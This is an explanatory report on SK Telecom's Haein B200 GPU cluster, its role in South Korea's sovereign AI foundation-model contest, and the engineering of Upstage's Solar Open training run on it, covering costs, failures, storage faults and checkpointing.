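# Haein: SK Telecom's Blackwell GPU cluster and South Korea's sovereign AI models

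## Before the launch: why the Korean government rented GPUs

Haein is a cluster of more than 1,000 NVIDIA B200 GPUs in SK Telecom's Gasan data centre in Seoul. SK Telecom, a South Korean telecoms company, opened it to paying customers on 1 August 2025, as Financial News' *SKT Launches 'Haein' GPU Cluster Based on B200* (2025) reported. The South Korean government chose it as one of two sources of rented computing power for a contest to build national AI models.

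### The basic terms

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first developed it to draw images on screens, but it also suits AI, because training a model consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. The American company NVIDIA makes the two types discussed here, the H100 and the newer B200, for data centres. The B200 belongs to a generation of chips that NVIDIA calls Blackwell.

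Large models are too big to train on a single GPU, so developers train them on a cluster. 서 (2026), in *SKT, 블랙웰 GPU 클러스터 '해인' CSAP 인증 획득*, describes a cluster as a system that links several GPUs for large-scale computation. During training, each GPU processes a share of the data or holds part of the model, and the GPUs keep exchanging results over a fast network. Few companies want to buy and run a cluster for one project. With GPU-as-a-Service (GPUaaS), they can instead rent GPUs that a provider keeps in its own data centre.

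The Korean contestants set out to train foundation models. Lokmat Times' *S. Korean tech consortiums launch projects for homegrown AI models* (2025) defines these as large systems, trained on broad data, that can perform different tasks. Other developers can adapt one to uses such as medicine or customer service without training a new model from scratch.

The term "sovereign AI" is used loosely. Edaily, a Korean business newspaper, describes it as AI that a nation builds and operates independently, with its own data and infrastructure. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, describe the Korean goal more narrowly, as a model that Korean organisations can train, modify and operate without depending on a foreign AI lab. Haein fits the narrower definition better because its GPUs are American. Kan and colleagues note that Korea still has no domestic supplier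 of leading AI chips at scale.

### SK Telecom becomes a GPU landlord

SK Telecom began preparing about a year before Haein opened. In July 2024 it agreed to invest $200 million in Penguin Solutions, an American company that designs and manages large computing systems. Financial News called this the largest AI investment in SK Telecom's history. The two companies set up a joint task force whose work included GPU rental.

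SK Telecom began renting out GPUs in December 2024, when it launched a GPU rental service (GPUaaS) built on H100s. That month Lambda, an American GPU rental company, also opened its Korea region, a site in the country from which it serves customers. SK Telecom later counted both as steps towards Haein. By then, GPU rental was an established part of the company's strategy, alongside AI data centres and "edge" AI, which runs models close to their users.

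SK Telecom had already pre-ordered B200s when the government began looking for GPUs to rent, according to a ministry official cited in RCR Wireless' *SK Telecom wins government AI bid in Korea*. This suggests the company would have built some kind of B200 cluster without the state contract. But it may have ordered early in the hope of winning government business, since the government had announced in February 2025 that it planned to use private GPUs.

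### The shortage

South Korea's National AI Committee (국가인공지능위원회) made the case for state help in *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), a plan it adopted on 20 February 2025. According to an official industry survey cited in the plan, South Korea had 1,961 H100s in 2023. Meta and Microsoft each had about 150,000.

The committee illustrated this with two training runs. A global company "M", evidently Meta, had trained a model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on about 16,000 H100s in 54 days. A Korean company "L", evidently LG, had trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 512 H100s in 120 days. The Korean run used about 61,000 GPU-days, a fourteenth of the other run's 864,000, but took more than twice as long. Long runs slow a developer's progress because it learns from each attempt, and at four months per attempt it gets only three a year.

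In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that it said it had developed with only 2,000 H800s, a slowed-down version of the H100 for the Chinese market. This suggested that Korea might need better algorithms more than it needed hardware. The committee accepted the point about algorithms but still saw a need for more hardware, because all of Korea had owned only about 2,000 H100s in 2023, a number that the world thought surprisingly small for one company.

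The committee's plan had three stages:

- At once, the state would make more use of GPUs that already existed in Korea, in public centres and at private cloud companies.
- By the first half of 2026 it would add the equivalent of 18,000 advanced GPUs, about 10,000 through a partnership with industry and 8,000 in a new national supercomputer.
- In the longer run a National AI Computing Centre would take over, with Korean-made chips supplying up to half of its capacity by 2030.

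The government planned its first-stage rental of GPUs from SK Telecom and Naver Cloud as a stopgap. On 15 April 2025, the ministries concerned issued a joint paper, 관계부처 합동's *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (2025). They proposed renting 1,000 H100s and at least 1,000 B200s for the contest for 157.6 billion won, and buying 10,000 GPUs for 1.46 trillion won. Contestants would use rented GPUs in 2025 and state-bought ones from 2026.

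By rough division, the purchase comes to 146 million won per GPU, including servers and operating software, and the rental comes to about 79 million won per GPU for at most a year. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the mix of chips differs and a tenant does not pay separately for electricity. Still, a year's rent at more than half the purchase price is hard to justify as a saving. The attraction of renting was speed, since purchase orders for the state's own GPUs could go out only in July 2025, with service in October at the earliest, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Begin Advanced GPU Services as Early as October*.

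### The contest

On 20 June 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT opened applications for the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, previously called the "World Best LLM" (large language model) project. Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works* reports that the ministry would choose up to five teams, which would aim for at least 95% of the performance of global models from the previous six months. Each team had to include university students and would propose its own method.

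The six-month clause makes the target move, so a team that reached 95% in December and then stopped improving would probably miss it by summer. But the ministry left open what the percentage would measure. It promised evaluations every six months that would combine a contest before the public and experts, benchmark tests with Korean-language and safety checks, and a count of the models that others had derived from each team's work. Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive* reported that in early August, with the teams already chosen, the ministry had still not fixed the exact method.

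The ministry offered each team GPUs, money for data and, if the team recruited researchers from abroad, matching funds of up to 2 billion won a year. A team would start with about 500 GPUs and could get more than 1,000 if it did well in the evaluations. GPUs accounted for 157.6 billion of the 193.6 billion won that the ministries had set aside in April, or 81%.

Fifteen consortia applied by the deadline of 21 July, according to AI Matters' *South Korea’s AI Ambitions Intensify as 15 Consortiums Compete*. Ten got through a review of their documents. On 4 August the ministry named the five winners; the losing finalists included Kakao and KT, two of the country's best-known technology companies, and a small startup called Motif Technologies. The Korea Times (2025), in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, described the teams as follows:

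| Team leader | Some of its partners | Aim | GPU support in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LG AI Research | LG Uplus, LG CNS, FuriosaAI | A model with both specialised and general abilities | Yes |
| Naver Cloud | Naver, Twelve Labs, universities | One "omni" model for many kinds of task | No (supplier) |
| NC AI | Lotte Innovate, universities | A package of language models with 200 billion parameters | Yes |
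| SK Telecom | Krafton, 42dot, Rebellions | AI agents for the public and for industry | No (supplier) |
| Upstage | Nota, Lablup, Flitto | A model on a par with the global leaders | Yes |

The ministry praised all five teams for building their models "from scratch" and letting other companies use them commercially. It planned to drop one team after each evaluation, starting at the end of December 2025, until two remained in 2027. All five asked for data. They would share datasets worth 10 billion won and broadcast video worth 20 billion, and each would get another 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets. Only Upstage asked for help with overseas staff.

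### How the rental worked

The ministry chose its GPU suppliers before it chose the competing teams. In May 2025, a month before the call for teams, it issued a tender for private GPUs in two segments. SK Telecom ranked first in the bidding to install 1,000 B200s, RCR Wireless reported in July, citing the Chosun Daily. Naver Cloud, the cloud arm of Korea's largest internet portal, became the other supplier.

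The government paid the two suppliers and lent their GPUs to Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research. According to Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*, the ministry set the support for 2025 at either 512 B200s or 1,024 H100s, which implies that it counted one B200 as two H100s. The rentals were to last until mid-2026, when the government would replace them with GPUs it had bought.

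These reports don't include a comparable figure for Naver Cloud, but it probably supplied the 1,000 H100s, since SK Telecom's 1,000 B200s match the B200 half of the April budget. Two teams with 512 B200s each and one with 1,024 H100s would then account for almost exactly the number of GPUs the state had planned to rent. If each B200 counts as two H100s, the total is 3,072 H100 equivalents, close to the figure of about 3,000 given by Kan and colleagues. This split is inferred from the totals, not taken from the contracts.

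In February the committee had estimated that a single independent model would need 2,000 H100s. Each supported team began with about half of that.

SK Telecom's selection caused a dispute. State tenders for GPU rental in January 2024 and January 2025 had admitted only companies certified under the Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP), the government's security test for cloud providers. The May tender also admitted companies that submitted an equivalent security plan. SK Telecom was the only top bidder without the certificate, and it had been seriously hacked earlier that year. Competitors who had spent heavily on certification felt punished for it. A ministry official told the Chosun Daily that there was "no preferential treatment", and that SK Telecom's plan met the standard and its B200s were already on order. SK Telecom did not obtain the certificate for Haein until July 2026, as 서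 reported.

### Suppliers and contestants at once

SK Telecom and Naver Cloud were now competing against teams whose GPUs they supplied, so the ministry excluded both from GPU support while they were renting to the project. They would become eligible in the second half of 2026.

The rule prevented the state from renting a company's GPUs and then giving them back to the same company free of charge. Its effect on the contest is harder to judge. The suppliers earned rent, and they had data centres and engineers that a startup such as Upstage could not match. But they had to find their own computing power to train their models, and SK Telecom could not use the B200s it had rented to the state. Suppliers also had to get through at least the December evaluation before they could receive any subsidised GPUs.

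Under the arrangement, the other three teams developed their models on machines that a rival operated. The argument over SK Telecom's security certificate was therefore about the security of their unfinished models as well as procurement rules.

### What an hour cost

Asia Business Daily gives one price: 31 billion won to rent 1,000 GPUs for one team in the second half of 2025. Suppose the state paid for every GPU around the clock, and the sum covered nothing but the rental. July to December has 184 days, or 4,416 hours, so the price is

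31,000,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 4,416) ≈ 7,000 won per GPU-hour,

or about $5 at the exchange rate of the time. The ministry named the teams only in August, however, and Haein opened on the first of that month. If the same money bought only August to December, 3,672 hours, the price rises to about 8,400 won, or $6. Any later start would push it higher still.

The cost per GPU-hour depends more on the type of GPU than on the month. The newspaper did not specify the type, but "1,000 GPUs" fits the ministry's offer of 1,024 H100s better than its offer of 512 B200s. If 31 billion won was the budget for either option, a team using B200s cost the state about 13,700 won per GPU-hour from July, or 16,500 from August. The 7,000-won figure is therefore a poor guide to what SK Telecom charged for Haein.

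Renting GPUs for three teams for the half-year, at 31 billion won each, would use 93 billion of the total budget of 157.6 billion won. The remaining 64.6 billion would cover two teams at the same rate in the first half of 2026, but not three. The government either expected the price to fall or expected the December evaluation to eliminate one of the teams.

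## August 2025: what SK Telecom built and switched on

SK Telecom announced Haein on 5 August 2025, four days after opening it to customers and a day after the science ministry named the five contest teams. The Gasan data centre belongs to SK Broadband, a subsidiary of SK Telecom. Haein is named after Haeinsa, a Buddhist temple that keeps the Tripitaka Koreana, scriptures carved on more than 80,000 wooden printing blocks. Financial News reported that SK Telecom presented the cluster as the future home of a "digital Tripitaka Koreana".

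### How big is it?

SK Telecom said at launch that the cluster had "over 1,000" GPUs. A year later, *英 텔레콤TV, SKT AI 팩토리 주목…"국가 AI 인프라 백본 역할"* (서, 2026) still gave the number as 1,000 or more. No exact count is public.

The only clue to Haein's exact size is *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a technical report by Lablup, a Korean company that makes software for managing GPUs. It covers 63 servers with 504 B200s in a cloud that SK Telecom operated for the contest. The report doesn't name the cloud, but it is almost certainly Haein. The servers it mentions are numbered between 68 and 124. If SK Telecom numbered its servers from 1, and these 63 were the second half, Haein has 126 servers and 1,008 GPUs. That would fit "over 1,000", but it is a guess based on the server numbers.

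The companies also disagreed about how Haein ranked in Korea. SK Telecom's English release called it "one of the largest", as did The Korea Times' *SK Telecom launches new sovereign GPU cluster* (2025). On the same day, Financial News called it the largest and highest-performing GPU rental service in the country. It also quoted Kim Myoung Gook, who runs that business at SK Telecom, as saying the company had prepared it "on the largest scale in Korea". Kim's statement in the English release does not include those words. VAST Data, the American company behind the storage system, made a broader claim in a press release that TelecomTV carried as *VAST Data collaborates with SK Telecom to optimise Korea’s largest AI infrastructure*. VAST's later case study, *SK Telecom and VAST Power Sovereign AI*, calls it only a "large-scale GPU cluster".

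None of these sources gives a ranking, so "one of the largest" is safer. The bolder claim may have been true of B200 clusters in August 2025, but it was soon outdated. According to the OECD, the internet company Kakao was preparing a single cluster of 2,040 B200s for the government, with a partial trial service before the end of 2025. NHN Cloud, another Korean provider, had an allocation of 7,656.

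### From chip to cluster

The fullest public parts list comes from Supermicro (2026), the American manufacturer of the servers, in a customer success story. It is marketing, but a manufacturer should at least know what it shipped. Each GPU server, or node, contains:

- eight B200s on a single NVIDIA module
- two Intel Xeon processors, which run the operating system and feed data to the GPUs
- 2.3 terabytes (TB) of ordinary memory
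- two NVIDIA network cards, each rated at 200 gigabits per second

Supermicro also supplied smaller servers for administration and for storage. Each storage server has one AMD processor and nine solid-state drives that together hold about 276 TB. VAST's software pools the storage servers so that every GPU node can read the same files.

Fans cool the GPU servers, so SK Telecom could put them into an existing data centre without further construction. NHN Cloud chose to cool its B200s with water, which removes heat more effectively but needs pipes and pumps. Supermicro assembled and tested SK Telecom's machines before delivery, which it says saved weeks compared with earlier installations.

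A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes per parameter, more than the 192 GB of memory on a B200. Training also requires room for intermediate results, which take up several times as much memory as the model. The model therefore has to be split across GPUs with fast connections between them.

Within a node, the data travels over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs. Lablup gives its speed as 1.8 TB per second, counting both directions, so each GPU can send 900 GB per second. Between nodes, the data travels over InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. Each node has eight InfiniBand ports, one per GPU. Each port runs at 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB per second, an eighteenth of what a GPU can send over NVLink. At these rates, copying the 200 GB model from one GPU would take about 0.2 seconds over NVLink and four seconds over InfiniBand.

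This gap affects how engineers divide the work. In the arrangement Lablup describes, the GPUs inside a node share the calculations for each layer of the model, which requires the most frequent exchanges. Different groups of nodes process different data, then combine their corrections to the model. Every group has to finish a step before the next step can begin, so one slow node delays the rest.

Storage and management traffic each have a separate network. Otherwise the nodes would compete for the same cables whenever they saved a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model used to resume training after a failure.

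### Dividing the cluster among customers

A GPU rental company has to keep its customers, or tenants, apart. The simplest way is to separate them physically, by giving each tenant its own servers and network equipment and rearranging the cables when a contract ends. SK Telecom says in *SKT's Haein Gains Momentum as a Core Driver of Korea's AI Strategy* (2026) that this can take days or weeks, depending on the size of the cluster. Its Petasus AI Cloud software instead separates the GPUs and the network logically, in less than an hour.

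Petasus began as a project for mobile networks. In 2020 SK Telecom was putting small data centres close to its 5G customers, and its engineers found that existing cloud software responded too slowly. They wrote their own and later adapted it to GPUs, according to *How SK Telecom and VAST Data Rewrote the Rules of GPU Virtualization* (Prickett, 2025). Prickett works for VAST, and much of the article is based on an interview with Jian Li, the SK Telecom engineer who leads Petasus development.

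Petasus always allocates whole GPUs. It can divide a node's eight GPUs into groups of two, four, six or eight, and the GPUs in a group keep their NVLink connection. For bigger jobs, it combines GPUs from many nodes into a virtual cluster that a tenant can use like a separate machine.

The harder task is to stop one tenant from reaching another's data. Many cloud services run customers' programs in containers, which start quickly but share a kernel, the core of the operating system. Li objects that an attacker who takes over the kernel can then reach the other containers that share it. Each virtual machine has its own kernel.

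The Japanese operator NTT Docomo Business explained how this works on its own Petasus installation in a case study for CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software. Each tenant gets a virtual machine with its own GPUs and its own share of the network hardware, so two tenants on the same server share no kernel, device or network path. Petasus builds on KubeVirt, an open-source program for running virtual machines, and adds the NVLink support that the standard version lacks. Haein probably works much the same way, though the case study covers only the Japanese installation. Haein itself has had at least one outside check, the government's cloud security certification, which 서 reported in July 2026.

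Virtual machines usually run somewhat slower than unvirtualised hardware. In SK Telecom's early tests, a virtual machine exchanged data with storage at only 3.6 GB per second, about a quarter of the speed of the same hardware without virtualisation. This was because all data had to pass through both the server's operating system and the virtual machine's. SK Telecom and VAST rerouted the data to bypass both kernels, which raised the speed to nearly 14 GB per second, level with the unvirtualised hardware. These figures come from a standard tool that reads and writes test files, so they are a poor guide to how fast a model trains.

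Blocks and Files' *VAST Data AI OS inside South Korea sovereign AI cloud GPU service* says that a virtual cluster can be set up in as little as 10 minutes, and VAST's case study says 5 to 10. NTT Docomo Business reported tens of minutes, compared with the five working days it had expected to need per tenant with physical servers. These figures are compatible with SK Telecom's "less than an hour" if the shortest ones refer to small clusters or leave out some of the preparation. None of the companies says how many GPUs its figure applies to.

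A few days of preparation would have made little difference to the contest teams, which kept their GPUs for months, but the saving matters more with short contracts. At 13,700 won per GPU-hour, the lower of the two B200 estimates above, leaving 1,000 GPUs idle for a week costs SK Telecom about 2.3 billion won in lost rent.

Two more programs run on top of Petasus. AI Cloud Manager schedules jobs for people who train models, assigning GPUs and run times so that several teams can share a cluster. It also helps put finished models into service. The GPUaaS Service Orchestrator shows the state of the GPUs, network and storage in one place, in real time. SK Telecom adds a monitoring tool that looks for unusual behaviour and is meant to catch faults early.

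SK Telecom has not published measurements of how well these upper layers work, and tenants do not seem to need all of them. On the 63 nodes Lablup studied, its own software, Backend.AI, scheduled jobs and restarted them after failures.

### What it can compute

Haein's yearly capacity can be estimated from the speed of one GPU. Take 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second as the B200's peak in dense 16-bit arithmetic, the usual yardstick for training. ("Dense" excludes a special mode that skips zeros, for which NVIDIA advertises twice the speed.) Real training runs fall well short of the peak because GPUs spend time waiting for data, so assume 40%. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, which gives

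1,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31,500,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

The ministry counted one B200 as two H100s, which makes Haein equivalent to about 2,000 H100s. In February 2025, the National AI Committee compared training runs by LG and Meta. By the ministry's count, and with equal efficiency, Haein could repeat LG's 120-day run in about a month and Meta's in 14 months. A contest team with 512 B200s would need roughly twice as long for each.

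The assumed 40% is the weakest part of the estimate. Lablup found that the GPUs were busy more than 99% of the time during stable training, but a GPU can be busy and still run far below its peak. The operators did not record how much text the model processed at each step, so they could not calculate the true percentage. Failures and gaps between tenants would lower the yearly total. On the other hand, Upstage trained its model partly in 8-bit arithmetic, which the B200 performs at up to twice the 16-bit speed.

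### How sovereign is it?

SK Telecom and its suppliers all call Haein sovereign. Supermicro says it ensures "technological independence" for Korea, and Prickett describes SK Telecom's task as building a cloud "sovereign from hardware to hypervisor", the software that runs virtual machines. The list of suppliers supports that description for the hypervisor but not for the hardware.

| Part of Haein | Supplier | Country |
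| --- | --- | --- |
| Building | SK Broadband | South Korea |
| Operation | SK Telecom | South Korea |
| Software that divides the cluster | SK Telecom | South Korea |
| GPUs and network cards | NVIDIA | United States |
| Servers | Supermicro | United States |
| Processors | Intel and AMD | United States |
| Storage software | VAST Data | United States |
| Storage drives | Solidigm | United States, owned by South Korea's SK hynix |
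| Data centre design and integration | Penguin Solutions | United States |

The table slightly understates the Korean share of the hardware. Kan and colleagues note that SK hynix, a memory-chip maker in the same group as SK Telecom, is one of NVIDIA's most important memory suppliers. Some of the memory in the B200s is therefore probably Korean, but Korea still needs NVIDIA to turn memory chips into a GPU.

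Korean operation still has practical value. A tenant's data and unfinished models stay in Seoul, under Korean law. GPUs that SK Telecom has already installed are also much harder to take away than access to a foreign AI model, which its developer can withdraw by choice or on its government's orders. Kan and colleagues cite the temporary US ban in 2026 on Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic.

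Korea still depends on the suppliers for spare parts, driver updates and the next generation of chips. When Upstage's training run hit a storage problem, engineers from NVIDIA and VAST helped find the cause. After a break with the United States, Korea would still have a working cluster, but it would slowly go out of date.

Kan and colleagues argue that Korea can pay for land, power and buildings, but that money alone will not give it a competitive AI chip industry or guarantee access to the newest foreign chips. Korea's two leading AI chip start-ups, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, remain behind NVIDIA and AMD in chips deployed, software maturity and commercial availability.

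SK Telecom took a step towards using more Korean chips on 9 November 2026, when it signed a memorandum of understanding with NVIDIA and Rebellions, a member of its contest team. The Korea Times' *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI* (2026) reports that the companies will connect NVIDIA's GPUs with Rebellions' NPUs (neural processing units, chips designed specifically for AI calculations) in systems for SK Telecom's data centres. The science ministry expects the partnership to create more uses for Korean chips.

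The agreement addresses only part of the objection. It could give Rebellions the large customer and experience at scale that it most lacks. But the chills will connect through NVLink Fusion, NVIDIA's programme for allowing other companies' processors into its systems, so SK Telecom would still depend on NVIDIA even where it bought fewer GPUs. The Korea Times gives no quantities or delivery dates and does not mention Haein. NVIDIA (2026) announced in June that SK Telecom's planned gigawatt-scale cloud will also use an NVIDIA platform.

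## August to December 2025: who used the cluster and how a training run went

SK Telecom had won the tender to install 1,000 B200s for the government, so the contest teams took up nearly all of Haein in 2025. Upstage was almost certainly one of them, and used its share to train a model called Solar Open.

### Which teams got the GPUs

In its statement on Haein's first six months, SK Telecom confirmed that the cluster was being used for the contest but named no team. The evidence that Upstage used Haein comes from Lablup's paper *From Detection to Recovery*, which covers 63 nodes. Upstage trained Solar Open on those nodes between August and December 2025, as part of the contest's "GPU track".

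The operator, the type of GPU, the storage supplier and the dates all match Haein. The inference would be wrong only if SK Telecom had a second large B200 cluster. Kim Taeyoon, who leads the company's model development, described its computing resources to Asia Economy in August 2025. He mentioned a cluster of A100s (the generation before the H100), a new H100 cluster and data centres still under development, but no other B200s.

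Upstage's 504 GPUs were one node short of the 512 the ministry offered. That leaves about 500 B200s, roughly enough for a second team on the same terms, probably LG AI Research or NC AI. Kan and colleagues don't break the GPUs down by team, so it is unclear which.

### Solar Open

Upstage chose the size of its model to fit the hardware. According to its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the company had 480 B200s and three months for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The 480 GPUs filled 60 nodes, and three more nodes served as spares.

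Solar Open has 102 billion parameters but uses 12 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer contains 128 small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One further expert handles every token. This mixture-of-experts design lets a model store a lot of knowledge without using all of it for every token.

Upstage pre-trained the model on 19.7 trillion tokens. Only 1.1 trillion of these, under 6%, were general Korean text, because good Korean text is scarce. Korean accounts for about 0.8% of the indexed web. Upstage used other AI models to generate 4.5 trillion of the tokens, partly to make up for the shortage.

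A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computation. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out the correction. The total is therefore

6 × 12 billion × 19.7 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

If every token had used all 102 billion parameters, the run would have needed about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than eight times as many. The figure does not count later training, which included another 1.15 trillion tokens aimed mainly at reasoning.

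### Nearly doubling the speed

Upstage's first attempts on the B200s were disappointing. Each GPU processed 4,000 tokens per second, only 25% more than the 3,200 that Upstage had reached on H200s (H100s with more memory). The ministry had counted one B200 as equivalent to two H100s. At 4,000 tokens per second, 480 GPUs would have taken 119 days to process 19.7 trillion tokens, a month longer than the target.

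Part of the problem was that the B200 was so new that some of the standard software did not yet support it, and Upstage's engineers had to patch that software by hand. They also found a mistake in the router's arithmetic. The router switched to 32-bit numbers for accuracy but did not switch back, which forced later calculations into the slower format. Correcting this raised the speed from 5,400 tokens per second to almost 6,200.

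Communication between nodes also slowed training. At first, Upstage spread a single copy of the model over all the GPUs, so that each GPU stored a slice and fetched the others when it needed them. Each GPU processed 5,500 tokens per second on 16 nodes, but only 4,267 on 60 nodes. Upstage then divided the 60 nodes into six groups of ten, each with a complete copy of the model. This kept most of the traffic within a group, and the speed recovered to 5,400.

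Upstage also tried splitting each layer's calculations within a node, the arrangement Lablup describes, but found no benefit for this model.

These and other changes raised the speed to 7,200 tokens per second. At that rate, the whole run would take 66 days, or about 760,000 GPU-hours. At 13,700 won per GPU-hour, the lower of the earlier estimates, it would cost 10.4 billion won, or roughly $7 million. The true figures were somewhat higher because Upstage needed time to reach that speed and lost some time to failures.

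The final speed can be used to check the earlier estimate of Haein's yearly capacity, which assumed that GPUs achieve 40% of their peak. At 7,200 tokens per second, each GPU did about 5.2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 23% of the 16-bit peak. If other tenants did no better, Haein's capacity is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations a year, rather than the estimated 3 × 10²⁵. The 23% excludes operations spent recalculating some intermediate results to save memory, because they did not train the model any further.

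### The storage fault

Upstage's early tests on two to four nodes went well, but when the company started the job on all 60 nodes, loading the training data took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes.

Each node was receiving data at 4 to 10 gigabytes per second, which looked normal, and the application logs showed only that the start was late. Engineers from Upstage, Lablup, SK Telecom, NVIDIA and VAST Data found the cause when they put their measurements on one timeline. Upstage's program was meant to read large files from beginning to end, but the storage system was receiving many small, scattered requests. These overwhelmed its metadata service, which keeps track of where files are.

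Most of the flood came from the way the program divided the data. Each worker (the copy of the program that runs on one GPU) opened the whole dataset before picking out its own share, so hundreds of workers waited for access to the same files. Upstage changed the program so that each worker opened only the files it needed, and VAST Data adjusted how its system deleted files and how far ahead it read. Start-up time fell to about eight minutes.

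Lablup argues that no single team could have found the fault. Upstage's account describes the change to its own program but not the work on the storage side. Both accounts report the same size of improvement, but neither shows how much each change contributed. A fault that appears only at 60 nodes is a good reason to test at full scale before the rental period starts.

Later restarts still took longer than eight minutes. Loading took a median of 31 minutes across 20 of them, probably because the nodes had to read a checkpoint as well as the training data. Loading used an average of only 21.5% of the storage system's maximum read speed, so a faster network would probably not have helped much.

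### What broke

Lablup collected 751 kinds of measurement from the nodes every 30 seconds for 55 days. In that time it recorded 17 failures:

- five NVLink faults
- two memory errors
- two GPUs that dropped off their server's internal connection
- one GPU whose control processor stopped responding
- two servers that could not be reached
- five other problems, such as unexplained slowness

Upstage's training log has a higher count, because a run can also stop for reasons other than hardware. There were 23 abnormal terminations in 1,294 hours of training, or one every 56 hours. With so few events, the true average could be anywhere between about 37 and 89 hours. Some of the 23 seem to have been stops by the operators, who preferred to interrupt a run just after a checkpoint.

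Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, roughly one for every 51,000 GPU-hours. Upstage had one termination for every 27,000 GPU-hours and one recorded failure for every 39,000. Upstage's rate was somewhat higher, as one might expect from newly released hardware, but the two companies' counts are defined too differently for a firm comparison.

Lablup also looked for warning signs in the ten GPU failures for which it knew the node and the exact time, comparing each failing node with the 59 healthy ones doing the same work. The failing node usually stood out, but only at the moment of failure, and no single measurement stood out every time. The comparison is useful for finding a broken node quickly, but not for replacing it before it fails.

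One possible exception was a GPU on node 124, which replaced 254 faulty rows of its memory with spare ones over the 55 days, most of them in a burst from late October. The GPU reported only errors that the hardware corrects by itself, which NVIDIA advises operators to ignore. Then its server stopped recognising it, and the operators had to replace it on 17 November.

### How often to save

After a failure, the run goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats everything since. Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work, but the GPUs pause for each one. A standard formula gives the interval at which the combined cost is lowest:

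best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures).

For most of the run, saving a checkpoint took about 18 seconds. With 56.2 hours (202,320 seconds) between failures, the result is √(2 × 18 × 202,320) ≈ 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes. Upstage saved every 133.5 minutes, about three times that interval.

The 18 seconds is an estimate, because Lablup's instruments took a reading only every 30 seconds. Even if saving took twice as long, the best interval under the formula would rise only to 64 minutes.

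The mistake also wasted little time. By the formula, pauses and repeated work take up 2.2% of training time when checkpoints are saved every 133.5 minutes and 1.3% when they are saved every 45, a difference of about 11 hours over the whole 1,294. In practice, the 23 terminations wiped out 22.6 hours of work, an average of just under an hour each. Saving three times as often would also have filled the disks faster, unless Upstage deleted old checkpoints. The data in storage had already grown by about 510 terabytes in 55 days.

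Upstage shortened the interval to 81.5 minutes for the last phase, in which the model learned to handle very long texts. That brought the overhead to within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum.

### Slow nodes and failed restarts

Some nodes ran slowly without crashing, and a single slow node held up the other 59. Lablup examined 224 multi-node jobs over 73 days to see which nodes each job left out. Nodes 74, 86 and 119 accounted for more than half of all exclusions. Most of these were deliberate. Operators gave a suspect node a small job of its own so that the scheduler would pass over it.

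None of the ten GPU failures that Lablup traced occurred on these three nodes, whereas node 71 failed three times. The slowest nodes were different from those that crashed most, and harder to identify. Nobody was logging the speed of each training step, so the operators noticed a slow node only when they compared whole sessions.

Setting nodes aside also used up the spares. The job needed exactly 60 nodes, so if all three spares were occupied, a single crash could stop the training until someone repaired or released a node. In one case technicians replaced faulty hardware, but nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the node could not rejoin. The software kept trying for hours to restart the job, without success.

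Lablup, which sells the software, compares these automatic restarts favourably with manual ones, but the comparison depends on what one counts:

| | Automatic | Manual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate given by Lablup | 4 of 12 series of attempts (33%) | 13 of 104 sessions (12.5%) |
| Success rate per restart | 4 of 61 (7%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Median wait before restarting | 11 minutes | 2 minutes |
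| Median downtime when recovery worked | 1.9 hours (4 cases) | 3.3 hours (17 cases) |

Lablup concludes that automatic recovery was 2.7 times as successful as manual recovery, while acknowledging that a series of automatic restarts has an advantage because it includes several attempts. Per restart, the automatic system succeeded less often. One series, with 30 failures in a row, accounts for much of the difference. Without that series, 4 of 31 automatic restarts succeeded, about the same rate as for manual restarts.

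The shorter downtime is also weak evidence, because people have to handle the harder faults. An automatic restart repeats the same job, which works best when the fault is temporary. Automatic restarts probably help most at night and at weekends. People usually restarted jobs quickly but sometimes took as long as seven hours, while the software nearly always tried again after 10 or 11 minutes.

Lablup says the failed series used up about 35 "GPU-hours", or 2.7% of training time. The percentage only makes sense if this means 35 hours of the whole cluster, or nearly 17,000 GPU-hours. Repeated work and failed restarts together took between two and three days, far less than the 53 days that Upstage's software improvements cut from the planned run.

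All these figures come from companies that took part in the project. Lablup has not released the underlying data because it is confidential, so outsiders cannot check its counts.

### SK Telecom's own model

In December 2025 SK Telecom presented its contest entry, A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters and uses 33 billion of them for each token. AAP's *SK Telecom Unveils A.X K1, Korea's First 500B-Scale Hyperscale AI Model* describes it as the first Korean model of that size.

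Asia Business Daily reported in August 2025 that SK Telecom planned to use Haein for its national model, and Supermicro's account of the cluster also mentions the SK Telecom consortium. But that same month, Kim told Asia Economy that until the second round his team would rely on the A100 and H100 clusters and the new data centres, without government GPUs.

SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) states that the developers pre-trained the model on H200s, so they did not use Haein's B200s for that stage. The report does not say where they did the later training, and they could have used Haein for some of it.

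They also don't say who owned the H200s. They mention the limits of "managed cloud environments" and give Amazon's network adapter as an example, which suggests that SK Telecom rented at least some of the GPUs from Amazon. If so, the company was renting older GPUs for its own use while renting out its newest ones to rivals.

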